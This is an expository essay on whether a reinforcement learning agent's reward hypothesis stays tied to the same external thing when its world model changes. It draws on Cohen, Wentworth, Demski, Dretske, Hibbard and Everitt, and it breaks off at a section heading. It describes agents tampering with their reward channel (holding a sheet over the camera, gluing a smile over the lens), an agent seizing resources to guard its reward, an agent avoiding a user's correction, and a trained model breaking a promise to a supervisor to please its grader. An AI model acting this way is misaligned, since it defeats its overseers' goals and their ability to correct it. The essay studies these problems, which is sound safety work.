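# Whether a reward hypothesis about the world stays fixed when the agent's world model changes

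## Reward hypotheses, world models and what staying anchored means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent takes actions and receives rewards and observations. The observations are its only data about its surroundings. It learns from experience how its actions affect later rewards, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. This method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

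An agent receives reward as a number, and if it can reason about its situation, it may form a hypothesis about what determines that number. It may conclude that reward depends on something in the world, such as whether a floor is clean, or that it depends on the reading of the instrument that checks the floor. The agent's later behavior depends on which conclusion it reaches. A hypothesis about floors also relies on the agent's concept of a floor, which can change as the agent learns. The question is whether the hypothesis is still about the same thing after that change.

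University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent's world model is its learned account of how the world works and how the agent's actions change it, for example that jokes tend to make people smile and loud noises do not. (The article uses "world model" more narrowly, for answers to the question of how actions cause rewards.) A latent variable is a quantity in the world model that never appears in the observations, such as a person's mood, which the agent has to infer from the face and voice. The ontology is the set of states, entities and features that the model uses to describe the world, which here includes people, faces, jokes and moods. A reward hypothesis is the part of the world model that equates the reward with some quantity, such as "Reward is 1 when the person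 in the room is smiling and 0 otherwise."

The agent's world model and its reward hypotheses would stay fixed if programmers could supply a finished model. They can do this for Go, because the rules fully describe the game. But in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen says, "I don't have a program for the real world". An agent that acts in the real world has to learn its model, and it may well have to revise its ontology as it learns.

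### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a thought experiment that makes the choice between reward hypotheses unusually clear. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. In reality, nobody knows how good the world is and any attempt to report it might be flawed, but the box is right by stipulation. The designers only need to get its number into a computer, so they point a camera at the box, run text-recognition software on the image, and pass the result to the agent as its reward.

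Cohen argues on Hear This Idea that nobody has convincingly shown how to replace the apparatus with an instruction to make the world better. An agent's program has actions and observations in it, and it is unclear where a sentence of English would go so that the program picks actions by what the sentence means. He does not claim that this is impossible. Replacing the box with economic statistics sent over the internet would still require a reward channel, which is the physical system that carries information from the thing the designers care about to the agent's reward input.

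The agent could explain its past rewards with a distal hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal one, that reward equals the number the camera sees. More generally, a distal hypothesis equates reward with a feature of the outside world, and a proximal hypothesis equates it with some stage of the signal that delivers the reward. There are many proximal hypotheses because the signal has many stages, such as the pattern of light between the box and the lens or, past the camera, the number on the wire after text recognition and the value in the memory cell from which the agent's program reads its reward.

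The terms come from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Cows reliably cause thoughts of cows, but so do cow-shaped patterns on the retina. The puzzle is why those thoughts are about cows rather than the patterns. In the reward version, the box corresponds to the cow and the camera to the eye.

Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, because on every past occasion the camera was looking at the box. If the box displayed 0.4, the camera saw 0.4 and the reward was 0.4. Write $H_{box}$ and $H_{cam}$ for the two hypotheses. Each assigns the same probability to the past, so in Bayes' rule the evidence cancels:

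$$\frac{\Pr(H_{box}\mid \text{past})}{\Pr(H_{cam}\mid \text{past})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{past}\mid H_{box})}{\Pr(\text{past}\mid H_{cam})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(H_{box})}{\Pr(H_{cam})}=\frac{\Pr(H_{box})}{\Pr(H_{cam})}$$

Whatever relative confidence the agent started with, it still has. A million more days of ordinary operation would not move it.

A sheet of paper would distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the agent writes 0.9 on a sheet and holds it between the camera and the box, which displays 0.4. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The reward is 0.9. As The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains, past rewards then no longer all match the number on the box, and the agent turns to maximising the number its camera sees.

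The experiment can only favor the proximal hypothesis. To refute it, the agent would need to see the reward match the number on the box while the camera saw a different number, and the wiring rules that out. Cohen and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". This is compatible with the experiment, which seems to do exactly that, because the sheet of paper settles only what the reward depends on, not what the designers meant by it. The agent may always conclude that the designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

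One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggests that the designers could hold up sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. But the designers need some way to tell the agent this, such as pressing a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button", which fits the data as well as before. It is a little more complicated, which may count against it, and Cohen would like people to find out whether adding many such complications could make an agent ignore proximal hypotheses altogether.

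The paper's argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. The second is that it plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information. The third is that its starting beliefs do not overwhelmingly favour the distal hypothesis, which Cohen thinks would be false for a program that only plays chess. The fourth is that experiments take few resources. If these four assumptions hold, the agent should run something like the test with the paper. The other two are that the agent could gain enough power to secure its reward against human interference, and that an advanced agent beats weaker opponents at any game it is possible to win. The paper needs these two for its conclusion about catastrophe, in which the agent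 takes every available joule to fortify its camera, but anchoring does not depend on them.

The earlier assumptions may also not hold for every design. Cohen says he has constructed an agent that does not plan in the assumed way. Experiments may also not be worthwhile for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, since each experiment uses up a large share of that period.

### Whether trained systems form reward hypotheses at all

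All this describes an idealised agent, and there is a serious argument that trained systems are nothing like it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is better understood as what shapes an agent than as what the agent pursues. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were presumably about recognising trash, going to it and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but Turner argues that it would still have no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought about it. On this view, the robot has no hypothesis about what its reward equals, because reward never figures in its reasoning.

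Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward in training. If the robot gets reward exactly when the trash is in the can, selection cannot favour robots that want reward over robots that want the trash in the can. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it.

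Cohen addresses this objection on Hear This Idea by describing an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few tries finding out what counts as success in each game. It must therefore treat some of its observations, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and this is all he means by reward. He also says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. He thinks evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that cannot train on imagined situations, whereas a learning algorithm with a world model can.

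Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different things. Turner's essay addresses "model-free" methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly without learning a model of the environment. It leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Cohen has in mind an agent that must work out its task as it goes. Turner's picture seems more natural for a robot with one fixed job, but it gets harder to maintain as the jobs become more varied and the instructions less complete.

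There is now some evidence from large models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Different copies got opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and the paper tested whether their behaviour followed those claims. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or finish the job. A late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Both checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

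So a model's beliefs about the source of its score can drive its behavior, and on this task they did so more strongly later in training. This falls short of showing a reward hypothesis in the full sense. The measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. The result also does not establish that the model contains a variable it equates with reward, let alone in what ontology. Whether trained systems have such a variable is still disputed. The question of anchoring arises only if they do, so the discussion from here on assumes an agent that has one.

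### Two ways to lose a distal hypothesis

The sheet of paper example shows one way an agent can lose its distal hypothesis. The hypothesis had a clear meaning and made a false prediction.

An agent can also lose the hypothesis without any failed prediction, because the terms of the hypothesis stop being clear. In the box example, this can happen even if nobody holds up any paper. At first, the agent's world model has a single entry for "the number on the box". After the agent learns some electronics, its new model has separate entries for the value stored in the box's memory and the panel of lit segments that displays it. The old hypothesis equated reward with the number on the box, which could now mean either one.

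The stored value and the lit segments agreed on every past occasion, so the agent can't use past rewards to choose between them. But they can differ. If the stored value is 0.8 and the top right segment of the 8 burns out, the panel reads 0.6. The old hypothesis was neither right nor wrong about this case, because its ontology had no way to describe it. The agent has to extend the hypothesis, and the choice matters because the lit segments are one step nearer to the camera than the stored value is. An agent that settles on the segments has moved its reward hypothesis slightly down the reward channel, even though no experiment required it to.

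*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the general problem earlier. If an agent's goal refers to the states or entities of its ontology, and the agent replaces that ontology, the goal may not be well defined in the new one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent with a reward hypothesis is in a slightly different position from one whose goal the designers wrote down, because it can still collect rewards and check its guesses against them. But every reward it collects has come through the reward channel, so if the agent breaks a segment of the channel to see what happens, the result will support the hypothesis that reward depends on the segments. Checking against reward therefore helps the agent learn what reward depends on, but it is a poor way to find out what the old hypothesis was about.

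The discussion from here on is about the change of ontology, which needs separate treatment because the usual precautions against the sheet of paper would not prevent it. The agent would still learn electronics even if experiments were hard to run or the camera were behind armoured glass.

### What counts as anchored

A reward hypothesis is anchored if it is still about the same external thing after the agent's ontology changes. This definition is too vague to apply, so we split it into two tests.

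The first test is that the new hypothesis must rank outcomes as the old one did wherever the old one applied, meaning wherever the old ontology could describe the situation and that description determined a reward. For the box, this includes every ordinary day when the panel works. If a world at 0.7 used to outrank a world at 0.4, it must still do so, even though the agent now describes both in terms of stored values and segments. Outcomes should include gambles, since an agent that is unsure of the consequences is always choosing between gambles. A new hypothesis could rank all the certain outcomes in the same order and still change how much risk is worth taking to reach a better one.

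The second test applies where the new ontology draws a distinction that the old one lacked. The new hypothesis must treat that distinction in a way that still tracks the same external thing as before.

The smiling person makes it easy to see why agreement on old ground is not enough. Suppose the agent starts out in a place with no photographs, and its ontology has a feature "smiling face in the room". Its reward hypothesis is that reward is 1 when that feature is present. Later it learns about photographs, and the one feature splits into a living person who smiles and a picture of one. (A split of this kind is called a refinement.) There are at least three ways to carry the hypothesis over:

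| New reward hypothesis | Agrees on old ground? | Counts a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is 1 when a living person smiles | Yes | No |
| Reward is 1 when a living person or a picture smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Reward is 1 when the camera's detector fires | Yes | Yes |

All of them pass the first test, since there were no photographs on old ground. If the old hypothesis tracked people, only the top row passes the second test. The bottom row is explicitly proximal. The middle row needs the most care. It groups people with photographs, which seem to have nothing in common here except that they set off the detector, yet it mentions no camera and looks like a claim about the outside world. An agent that holds this hypothesis would have no objection to gluing a printed smile over its lens, as the imagined agent in the University of Oxford article does.

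The second test requires a fact about which external thing the old hypothesis was following, and the old ontology did not separate the candidates. Finding that fact is a version of what researchers call the pointers problem, which is how to specify a latent variable of one world model so that its referent can be identified in another. Sometimes there may be no such fact. Suppose the agent next learns to tell felt smiles from posed ones. If its hypothesis was about the movement of faces, both count, and if it was about cheerfulness, only the felt ones do. Perhaps nothing in the agent's history or its old model favours either reading. Anchoring is then undetermined for that distinction, which is different from the hypothesis having drifted.

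An anchored hypothesis is still about the same thing after the world model changes, but that thing may never have been what the designers wanted. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known agent that was supposed to collect a coin and learned to run to the right instead. If we describe that agent as having a reward hypothesis, the hypothesis is distal, because the right-hand end of the level is as much a part of the agent's world as the coin is. The hypothesis could stay anchored through any number of changes in the world model while the agent kept running right.

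Cohen considers a less silly case, in which an agent gets its reward from a person at a computer entering how satisfied they are. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the person's satisfaction. Cohen told Hear This Idea that maximising this is "not quite what we want", though he thinks it would at least require a pretty good world. Now suppose the agent's model improves until it can distinguish being satisfied from having a life that is going well, and its reward hypothesis shifts to the latter. The designers might welcome the change, but the hypothesis would still have failed the first test if the old ontology could already describe people who were satisfied while their lives went badly, because it would now rank those cases differently.

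## Finding what a reward hypothesis is attached to

To check whether a reward hypothesis is still about the same thing, we need to know what it was about before. The sentence "Reward equals the number on the box" is not enough to determine this, because it is an English description of something inside the agent's program, and a program can hold such a hypothesis in several ways. These normally give the same results, but they give different results when the world model changes, because some of them tie the hypothesis to the part of the model that is changing.

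### Four kinds of attachment

The simplest option is to attach the hypothesis to a variable in one world model. The model contains a variable for the number on the box, and the hypothesis equates reward with that variable. If the agent renames its variables and makes the same change in the hypothesis, the hypothesis keeps its meaning. But if the variable splits into the stored value and the lit segments, as it did when the agent learned electronics, the hypothesis specifies the reward only when the two agree. If a new model contains nothing like the old variable, the hypothesis no longer refers to anything in the model.

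Many learned models have no labelled variables for a hypothesis to attach to. A neural network represents its surroundings as a long list of numbers, called features, and there may be no single feature that stands for the box. The hypothesis may then attach to a readout, a function fitted to those features, such as a weighted sum that matched the number on the box in a set of known cases. This makes renaming dangerous, because if further training moves the information from feature 12 to feature 40, the readout still uses feature 12. A program that looks up a deleted variable stops with an error, but the readout still returns a number, so the problem may go unnoticed. After a split, the readout may follow the stored value, the segments or a mixture, depending on weights that nobody chose with this distinction in mind.

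The hypothesis could also attach to whatever satisfies a description, such as "the display that the camera faces". Renaming the variables does not change what the description refers to, because it does not use their names to find its target. If a variable is split, the description still has a definite target provided that only one of the new variables fits. In this case the lit segments fit and the stored value does not, so the agent has an answer, though perhaps the wrong one. A description can even survive the replacement of the whole ontology if something in the new one still fits it. But "display" and "camera" are terms of an ontology too, so the designers now have to ask what those words refer to, instead of asking this about the box. That helps only if the words are more stable than the thing they describe.

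Finally, the hypothesis can attach to the history of observations, meaning the full record of what the agent has done and received. Reward is then a function of that record with no latent variables, so the function stays the same when the agent revises its ontology. But any two situations with the same record get the same reward. If someone slips a sheet reading 0.9 in front of the lens while the agent is switched off, the record and the reward are the same as if the box had gone up to 0.9.

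| The hypothesis attaches to | Variables renamed | One variable split | Ontology replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable of one model | Survives if the renaming covers the hypothesis | No answer where the parts differ | No answer |
| A readout of internal features | Fails silently until someone refits it | Follows either part or a mixture | Returns a number that may mean nothing |
| A description | Survives | Survives if exactly one part fits | Survives if something still fits |
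| The history of observations | Survives | Survives | Survives |

An agent can combine these methods. A designer might write a description, use it once to find a variable, and from then on refer only to the variable. Such a hypothesis would be written as a description but would fail in the same way as one attached directly to a variable.

### The pointers problem

The trouble with attaching anything to a variable of one model has been a topic in AI safety for some time. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, sets it out for a textbook agent that stands in for a human being whom an AI is trying to help. The agent has a world model $M$, a network of variables $X$ with arrows from causes to effects. It has a utility function $u$, which scores how good a state of those variables is. It then picks the action

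$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[u(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(A=a)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(A=a)$ means that the agent sets its action to $a$, and the subscript $M$ means that the agent takes the expectation according to its own model.

Most of the variables in $X$ are latent. Eyes receive light, and the model infers trees and cars from it. Describing the world at a finer level does not avoid this, because atoms are latent too, and no video of a tree can determine where each of its atoms is. Replacing $u$ with reward gives the form of a distal reward hypothesis, which equates reward with a function of latent variables. The most proximal hypothesis uses only the number that the agent receives.

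The function $u$ takes $X$ itself as its input, not the agent's estimate of $X$, and this affects how the agent plans. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the agent considers holding up a sheet that reads 0.9 in front of the camera. Under the agent's model, the sheet does not change the number on the box, so the expected number is still 0.4 and the plan gains nothing. An agent that cared about what the camera would lead a forgetful later self to believe would score the same plan at 0.9. In an example from Wentworth, an AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down the worlds with mass graves in the news, and the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news.

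An agent should pursue the real thing rather than its estimate of it, but so far the real thing is only a variable in the agent's model. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as saying which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and what "correspond" means.

Some variables in a person's world model correspond to nothing in the world. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do. Concepts like "tree" seem more likely to have a referent. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and an observer can learn about the others by examining one, so even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to pick out the pattern. Predictive usefulness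 is therefore a decent sign that a variable has a referent, though it isn't enough to identify the referent.

Another difficulty is that the agent may never estimate $X$. Wentworth's agent evaluates its model lazily, working out each part only when it needs it, so it can care about people it will never think of. To choose an action, it only has to know how $u$ changes with the things the action affects, and never has to compute all of $u$. This limits the obvious check for anchoring a new hypothesis, which is to compare its values with the old estimates, because there may be no estimates for much of what the old hypothesis covered.

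Even when the agent estimates $X$, the data may not determine it. For example, a smiling face may be a rictus grin, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell which from more observations of the same kind. Watching the agent's behavior doesn't help much either, because its choices depend on its estimates and provide no evidence of how it values things they can't affect.

Wentworth's problem involves a human and an AI. When an agent revises its own world model, its old model takes the human's place and its new model takes the AI's. This makes one part of the problem easier. The AI has to infer the human's model from the outside, but an agent can keep a copy of its old model and run both models on the same observations. The agent can then see what value the old model would have estimated, but it still needs to find out what the old model was estimating.

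The agent then faces the dilemma Wentworth describes. If it plans with the old model, it relies on predictions it knows are worse, but the new model may not contain the variable that its hypothesis mentions. Better predictions also don't guarantee a better estimate of the old variable, because people usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts sense data. A new model might predict every camera frame more accurately without giving a better estimate of "the number on the box" in any clear sense.

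### Demski's restatement and his doubt about matching rules

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates the pointers problem from several others often confused with it, such as working out a person's values from behaviour. The remaining difficulty is that people seem to value actual states of the world rather than their own estimates, yet they seem able to state what they value only in the terms of their own model. A helper with a better model may not share those terms.

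Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition that produces many symptoms, but which many psychologists believe is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. He compares two networks over the same five variables. One connects every variable directly to every other, and the other adds a latent variable that accounts for all the correlations. The two could fit the data equally well, and the one with the latent variable may be shorter to write down or faster to run. People adopt latent variables because they are convenient, and then come to care about them. But anyone who takes the latent variable literally believes in an extra fact, which could in principle vary while the five variables stayed the same.

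Suppose an AI understands all the links but has no variable for depression. It should be able to treat depression better than people can, yet nothing in its model matches what they want treated. It could aim to convince people that their depression is cured, which is clearly wrong, or fall back on the cruder human model and throw away what it knows. Demski reads Wentworth as suggesting that the AI find the most faithful translation it can between the two ontologies and serve the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because sometimes there is no good translation, and a system that always uses the best available one will then use a bad one with full confidence.

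Demski's alternative starts from the person who wants help, who can have beliefs about how well the AI tracks depression without understanding how the AI models it. Let $X$ be the latent variable for depression in the person's model $M$, $\hat{X}_{old}$ the person's estimate of $X$, and $\hat{X}_{new}$ the AI's estimate. Demski requires that, according to $M$, $\hat{X}_{new}$ correlates robustly with $X$. Correlation with $\hat{X}_{old}$ would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling the person. The condition also allows the person to trust the AI's estimate over their own, as most people would defer to a psychiatrist who had just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression.

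An agent could apply the same test to itself, but only before it gives up its old ontology. Its old model might already imply that a technician who opens the box and measures the circuits can determine the number more accurately than a camera can in bad light. A new variable that matches the technician's measurements would then be a better guide to the number on the box by the agent's old standards. The test is inconclusive if the old model implies nothing about technicians' accuracy.

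The test relies on the agent's own standards, and here Demski disagrees with the idea of a general matching rule. If a latent variable does not exist objectively, no fact outside the person determines which of two models tracks it more accurately, so the person has to decide, including whether to keep the variable at all. He imagines someone who explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the wishes of ancestral ghosts, then learns that there are no ghosts. This person might keep the values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop every value that the ghosts supported and keep dancing and physical pleasure, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. A rule that changes as little as possible would presumably always produce the first reaction. But the person may not trust that reaction, or any other they can now imagine having, and may want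 to think for a long time before deciding.

This is a good objection to a rule that always returns an answer, but it is weaker against one that finds the easy correspondences, such as trees, and reports an error for ghosts instead of returning the nearest substitute.

Demski's view may also not apply to artificial agents. People have habits and opinions about how to revise a concept, so it makes sense to defer to them. But a program that learns from reward may judge revisions to its reward hypothesis only by how well they predict reward, which favours hypotheses about the reward signal itself.

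### Why a thought concerns the cow

Philosophers of mind have worked on a version of this question that involves no designer. The problem of distal content is to explain why a thought of a cow is about the cow and not the pattern on the retina.

Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) discusses marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line the bacteria up with the Earth's magnetic field, which in their part of the world leads them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. The magnet's orientation might represent oxygen-free water or only the direction of the local field. Dretske finds no good reason to prefer the more distant candidate, oxygen-free water, when there is only one route from the world to the internal state.

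Dretske's solution is to consider an animal that can detect a predator by sight or by smell, where either one puts it into the same internal state. That state reliably accompanies the predator, but not its look or its smell, because sometimes the animal detects only one of them. An opponent can answer that the state correlates equally well with "this look or that smell". Dretske replies that animals learn. Once the animal also learns to recognise the predator's footprints, the list of near causes is longer, and it may change again. The predator fits the state over its whole history, and no fixed list of near causes does.

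This gives a test for the box. Suppose that besides the camera, the agent has a data cable that reads the box's memory, and its old model inferred a single "number on the box" from both. When that variable splits, the new model contains one path from the memory through the segments to the camera and another from the memory through the cable. Only the stored value lies on both paths, so it is the better candidate for what the old variable tracked. If a segment burns out, the old model would have treated the disagreement between camera and cable as an error on one side or the other, whereas the agent can use the new model to identify which side was wrong. If the agent had only a camera, this test would give no reason to prefer the stored value to the segments.

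Having several routes also makes the near hypotheses more complicated. "Reward is what the camera sees" has to become a rule about the camera, the cable and how to combine them. Cohen's suggestion on the Hear This Idea podcast of adding complications to the near hypothesis relies on much the same effect.

But Dretske's argument has a gap when it is applied to reward. However many instruments the designers install, the results must end up as one number in one memory cell, which lies on every route and stays the same when the designers add another. In the animal, the corresponding place is the internal state itself, and few people would suppose that a thought of a predator is about itself. But a hypothesis that reward equals the value in a memory cell is sensible. Dretske's argument can therefore count against the view that the hypothesis is about the camera or the cable, but not against the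 view that it is about the memory cell.

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan starts with the consumer of a representation, the part of the organism that uses it. She asks what has to be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why evolution kept it. In the bacteria, the consumer is the machinery that swims. It kept their ancestors alive by taking them to oxygen-free water, which required the magnet to point there. On her account, the magnet represents oxygen-free water even though there is only one route, and a bar magnet beside the tank makes it misrepresent.

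Applied to the agent, Millikan's approach might assign it a proximal hypothesis rather than one about the box, even though it assigns the bacteria a distal representation. The consumer would be the part of the program that plans, and training would play the role of evolution. A pattern on a frog's retina cannot feed the frog, so natural selection depends on whether the frog catches the fly. A reinforcement learner's learning rule, however, depends only on the number it receives, and a given number changes the agent in the same way whether or not the box showed that number. The designers could change this by also inspecting the agents' work and discarding the ones that cheated, since the state of the world would then help to explain which agents survived.

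Under both theories, what a representation is about depends on its causes or its history. Neither theory predicts what the agent will do next. Dretske's test may identify the stored value as what the hypothesis is about, while the agent goes on to pursue the lit segments. In that case, the test has shown that the hypothesis is no longer anchored.

### Two designs that have to find the target

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) is an early proposal for addressing the problem directly. Hibbard worried that an agent could gain control of its own inputs and feed itself pleasant observations. In his proposal, the agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model instead of from the observations. Faking an observation should then bring no benefit if the model represents it as fake.

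The designers cannot write the utility function in terms of the agent's model because the agent has not learned that model yet. Instead, they attach it by description, writing a specification that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. Hibbard accepts that such specifications are assumptions about the environment and that his approach will not work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

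The design assumes that the learned model will contain a recognisable structure for the target and that nothing else in the model will fit the specification. For the agent that gets reward for smiles, "a warm body that moves its own mouth" would exclude the photograph, but the designers would have to foresee photographs or exclude them by luck. When the model changes, an agent that kept the specification can run the match again on the new model, but one that kept only the result of the first match has a hypothesis attached to a variable, with the weaknesses of that attachment. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that Hibbard showed his method working only in specific cases.

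In their own analysis, they illustrate a version of his idea with an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks around a small grid of tiles. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. One tile covers part of the agent's view with a fake diamond. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

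Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's remedy of computing reward from the agent's belief state, the summary of past observations and actions that it uses to predict what it will see next. In this grid, training on prediction encourages the belief state to include the real positions of the diamonds. Trying to add a fifth fake diamond clears the lens, and a model that has kept track of the real diamonds will then predict the view better. If nothing could ever clear the lens, training on prediction would not encourage the model to remember what was behind the fakes. The paper states the general condition that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. A reward function cannot use information that the belief state lacks, so the problem Wentworth raises, that the data may not settle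 a latent variable, limits this remedy in practice.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, which makes it a readout. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward function returns the first number. When the agent switches from the first model to the second, its reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1 only because the states are represented in a different order. The diamond has not moved, and the agent is as confident as before. From then on, the agent gets more reward for believing that the diamond is somewhere else. Either tampering by the agent or ordinary further training could cause the switch.

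A separate part of the design concerns how the agent judges its plans. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards that it expects to receive, including rewards from whatever reward function it will have by then. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at that time, the agent could instead judge every future state by the reward function it has now, at time $k$:

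$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{in place of}\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

Here $m$ is the last time step. An agent that plans this way gains nothing directly from a future reward function that assigns higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. They treat the predictive model the same way, so the agent judges future beliefs as its present model would represent them.

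The agent's behaviour still depends on whether it takes into account that its later self will plan differently. In another version of the grid, the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly gives more reward for rocks than for diamonds, and a user is ready to correct it. An agent that anticipates that its later self will have a different aim avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its present reward function will stay in use, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

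With belief-based rewards, the agent that looks ahead may want to keep its hypothesis attached by refusing to update its predictive model, because a new model could lead its later self to pursue something else. The agent that ignores the coming change has no motive to interfere with its model. Everitt and colleagues argue that this gives a stable relationship between states of the world and belief states, so a reward function could, at least in principle, interpret the belief states. But further training can still change the model, and a fixed reward function will then misinterpret the new beliefs.

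They also consider attaching reward to the history, and prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, reliably does the task. In the grid, this function rewards the agent only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. They acknowledge that anyone who could write it could more easily program the moves. A more useful function would have to recover the positions of the diamonds from the history, whatever route the agent took, so its author would still have to find the target. The belief state contains no information that the history lacks, but the agent has already done much of this work in forming it.

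Everitt and colleagues mention another option for an agent that wants to keep both its aim and its ability to learn. Each update of the predictive model could come with a corresponding update of the reward function. In the example with the two numbers, the updated reward function would return the second number instead of the first. The right update is much less obvious when the new model has three states where the old one had two.

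## Classifying the change in the world model

If a new model only swaps the positions of two numbers, as in the example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent still describes the world as it did before, and the reward function just has to read a different position. Other changes make the reward function harder to repair, and how much harder depends on how the new states correspond to the old ones.

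Let $O_1$ be the set of states in the old ontology and $O_2$ the set in the new one. The old reward hypothesis gives a number $R_1(s)$ for each state $s$ in $O_1$. Suppose there is a translation map $f$, which takes each new state to the old state that covered the same situation. The agent can then carry its reward over by finding the old state and using its number:

$$R_2(s)=R_1(f(s))\quad\text{for each } s \text{ in } O_2$$

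In a renaming, the new and old states match one to one, with none left over. In a refinement, several new states match one old state, as when "the number on the box" became the stored value and the lit segments. In a merging, one new state matches several old ones, so there is no single old state for $f$ to return. An enlargement adds states the agent had never conceived of. For example, an agent that assumed the box always displays a number may learn that the display can go blank. In a replacement, the new states do not match the old ones at all, as when a physics of quantum fields replaces one of solid little atoms.

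| Change | Map from $O_2$ to $O_1$ | Does the old reward have a value everywhere? | Is the value unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | One-to-one | Yes | Yes |
| Refinement | Many-to-one | Yes, if the agent ignores the new distinction | No, because other rewards also fit the old cases |
| Merging | None, because one new state matches several old ones | Only where the merged states had equal rewards | Only where the merged states had equal rewards |
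| Enlargement | Covers only the states that were there before | No | Only on the states that were there before |
| Replacement | None, or only an approximate one | No | No |

One discovery can cause several of these changes at once. An agent that learns electronics may split the number on the box, add the possibility of a blank display and renumber its features. Of these changes, only renaming the features leaves the agent with nothing to decide.

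### Refinement: which carbon counts

In one example of refinement, an agent has the reward hypothesis "one point per carbon atom in diamond" and then learns that carbon comes in isotopes, versions of the element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13. The agent could keep counting every carbon atom or count only carbon-12.

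| A diamond of 1,000,000 atoms | All carbon counts | Only carbon-12 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1,000,000 | About 989,000 |
| Pure carbon-13 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The two counts differ by about 1% on natural diamond and completely on pure carbon-13 diamond. The 1% difference hardly affects what the agent does. If all natural diamond has the same mix of isotopes, one count is always 0.989 times the other, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, including gambles. So watching the agent work with natural diamond couldn't reveal which hypothesis it holds. But given a warehouse full of carbon-13, an agent with the first hypothesis would turn it all into diamond, while an agent with the second would leave it alone.

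The formula above maps both isotopes to the old state, so both get one point. This seems right for carbon, and using the same rule for every refinement would keep the agent from adding distinctions that its old hypothesis lacked. But the rule would also give the full point to the photograph of a smile, because the agent would have classified the photograph as "smiling face in the room" under its old ontology too. Ignoring a new distinction is safe only if the old hypothesis was about the broader category, which is uncertain.

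### Merging: an average that the agent can spoil

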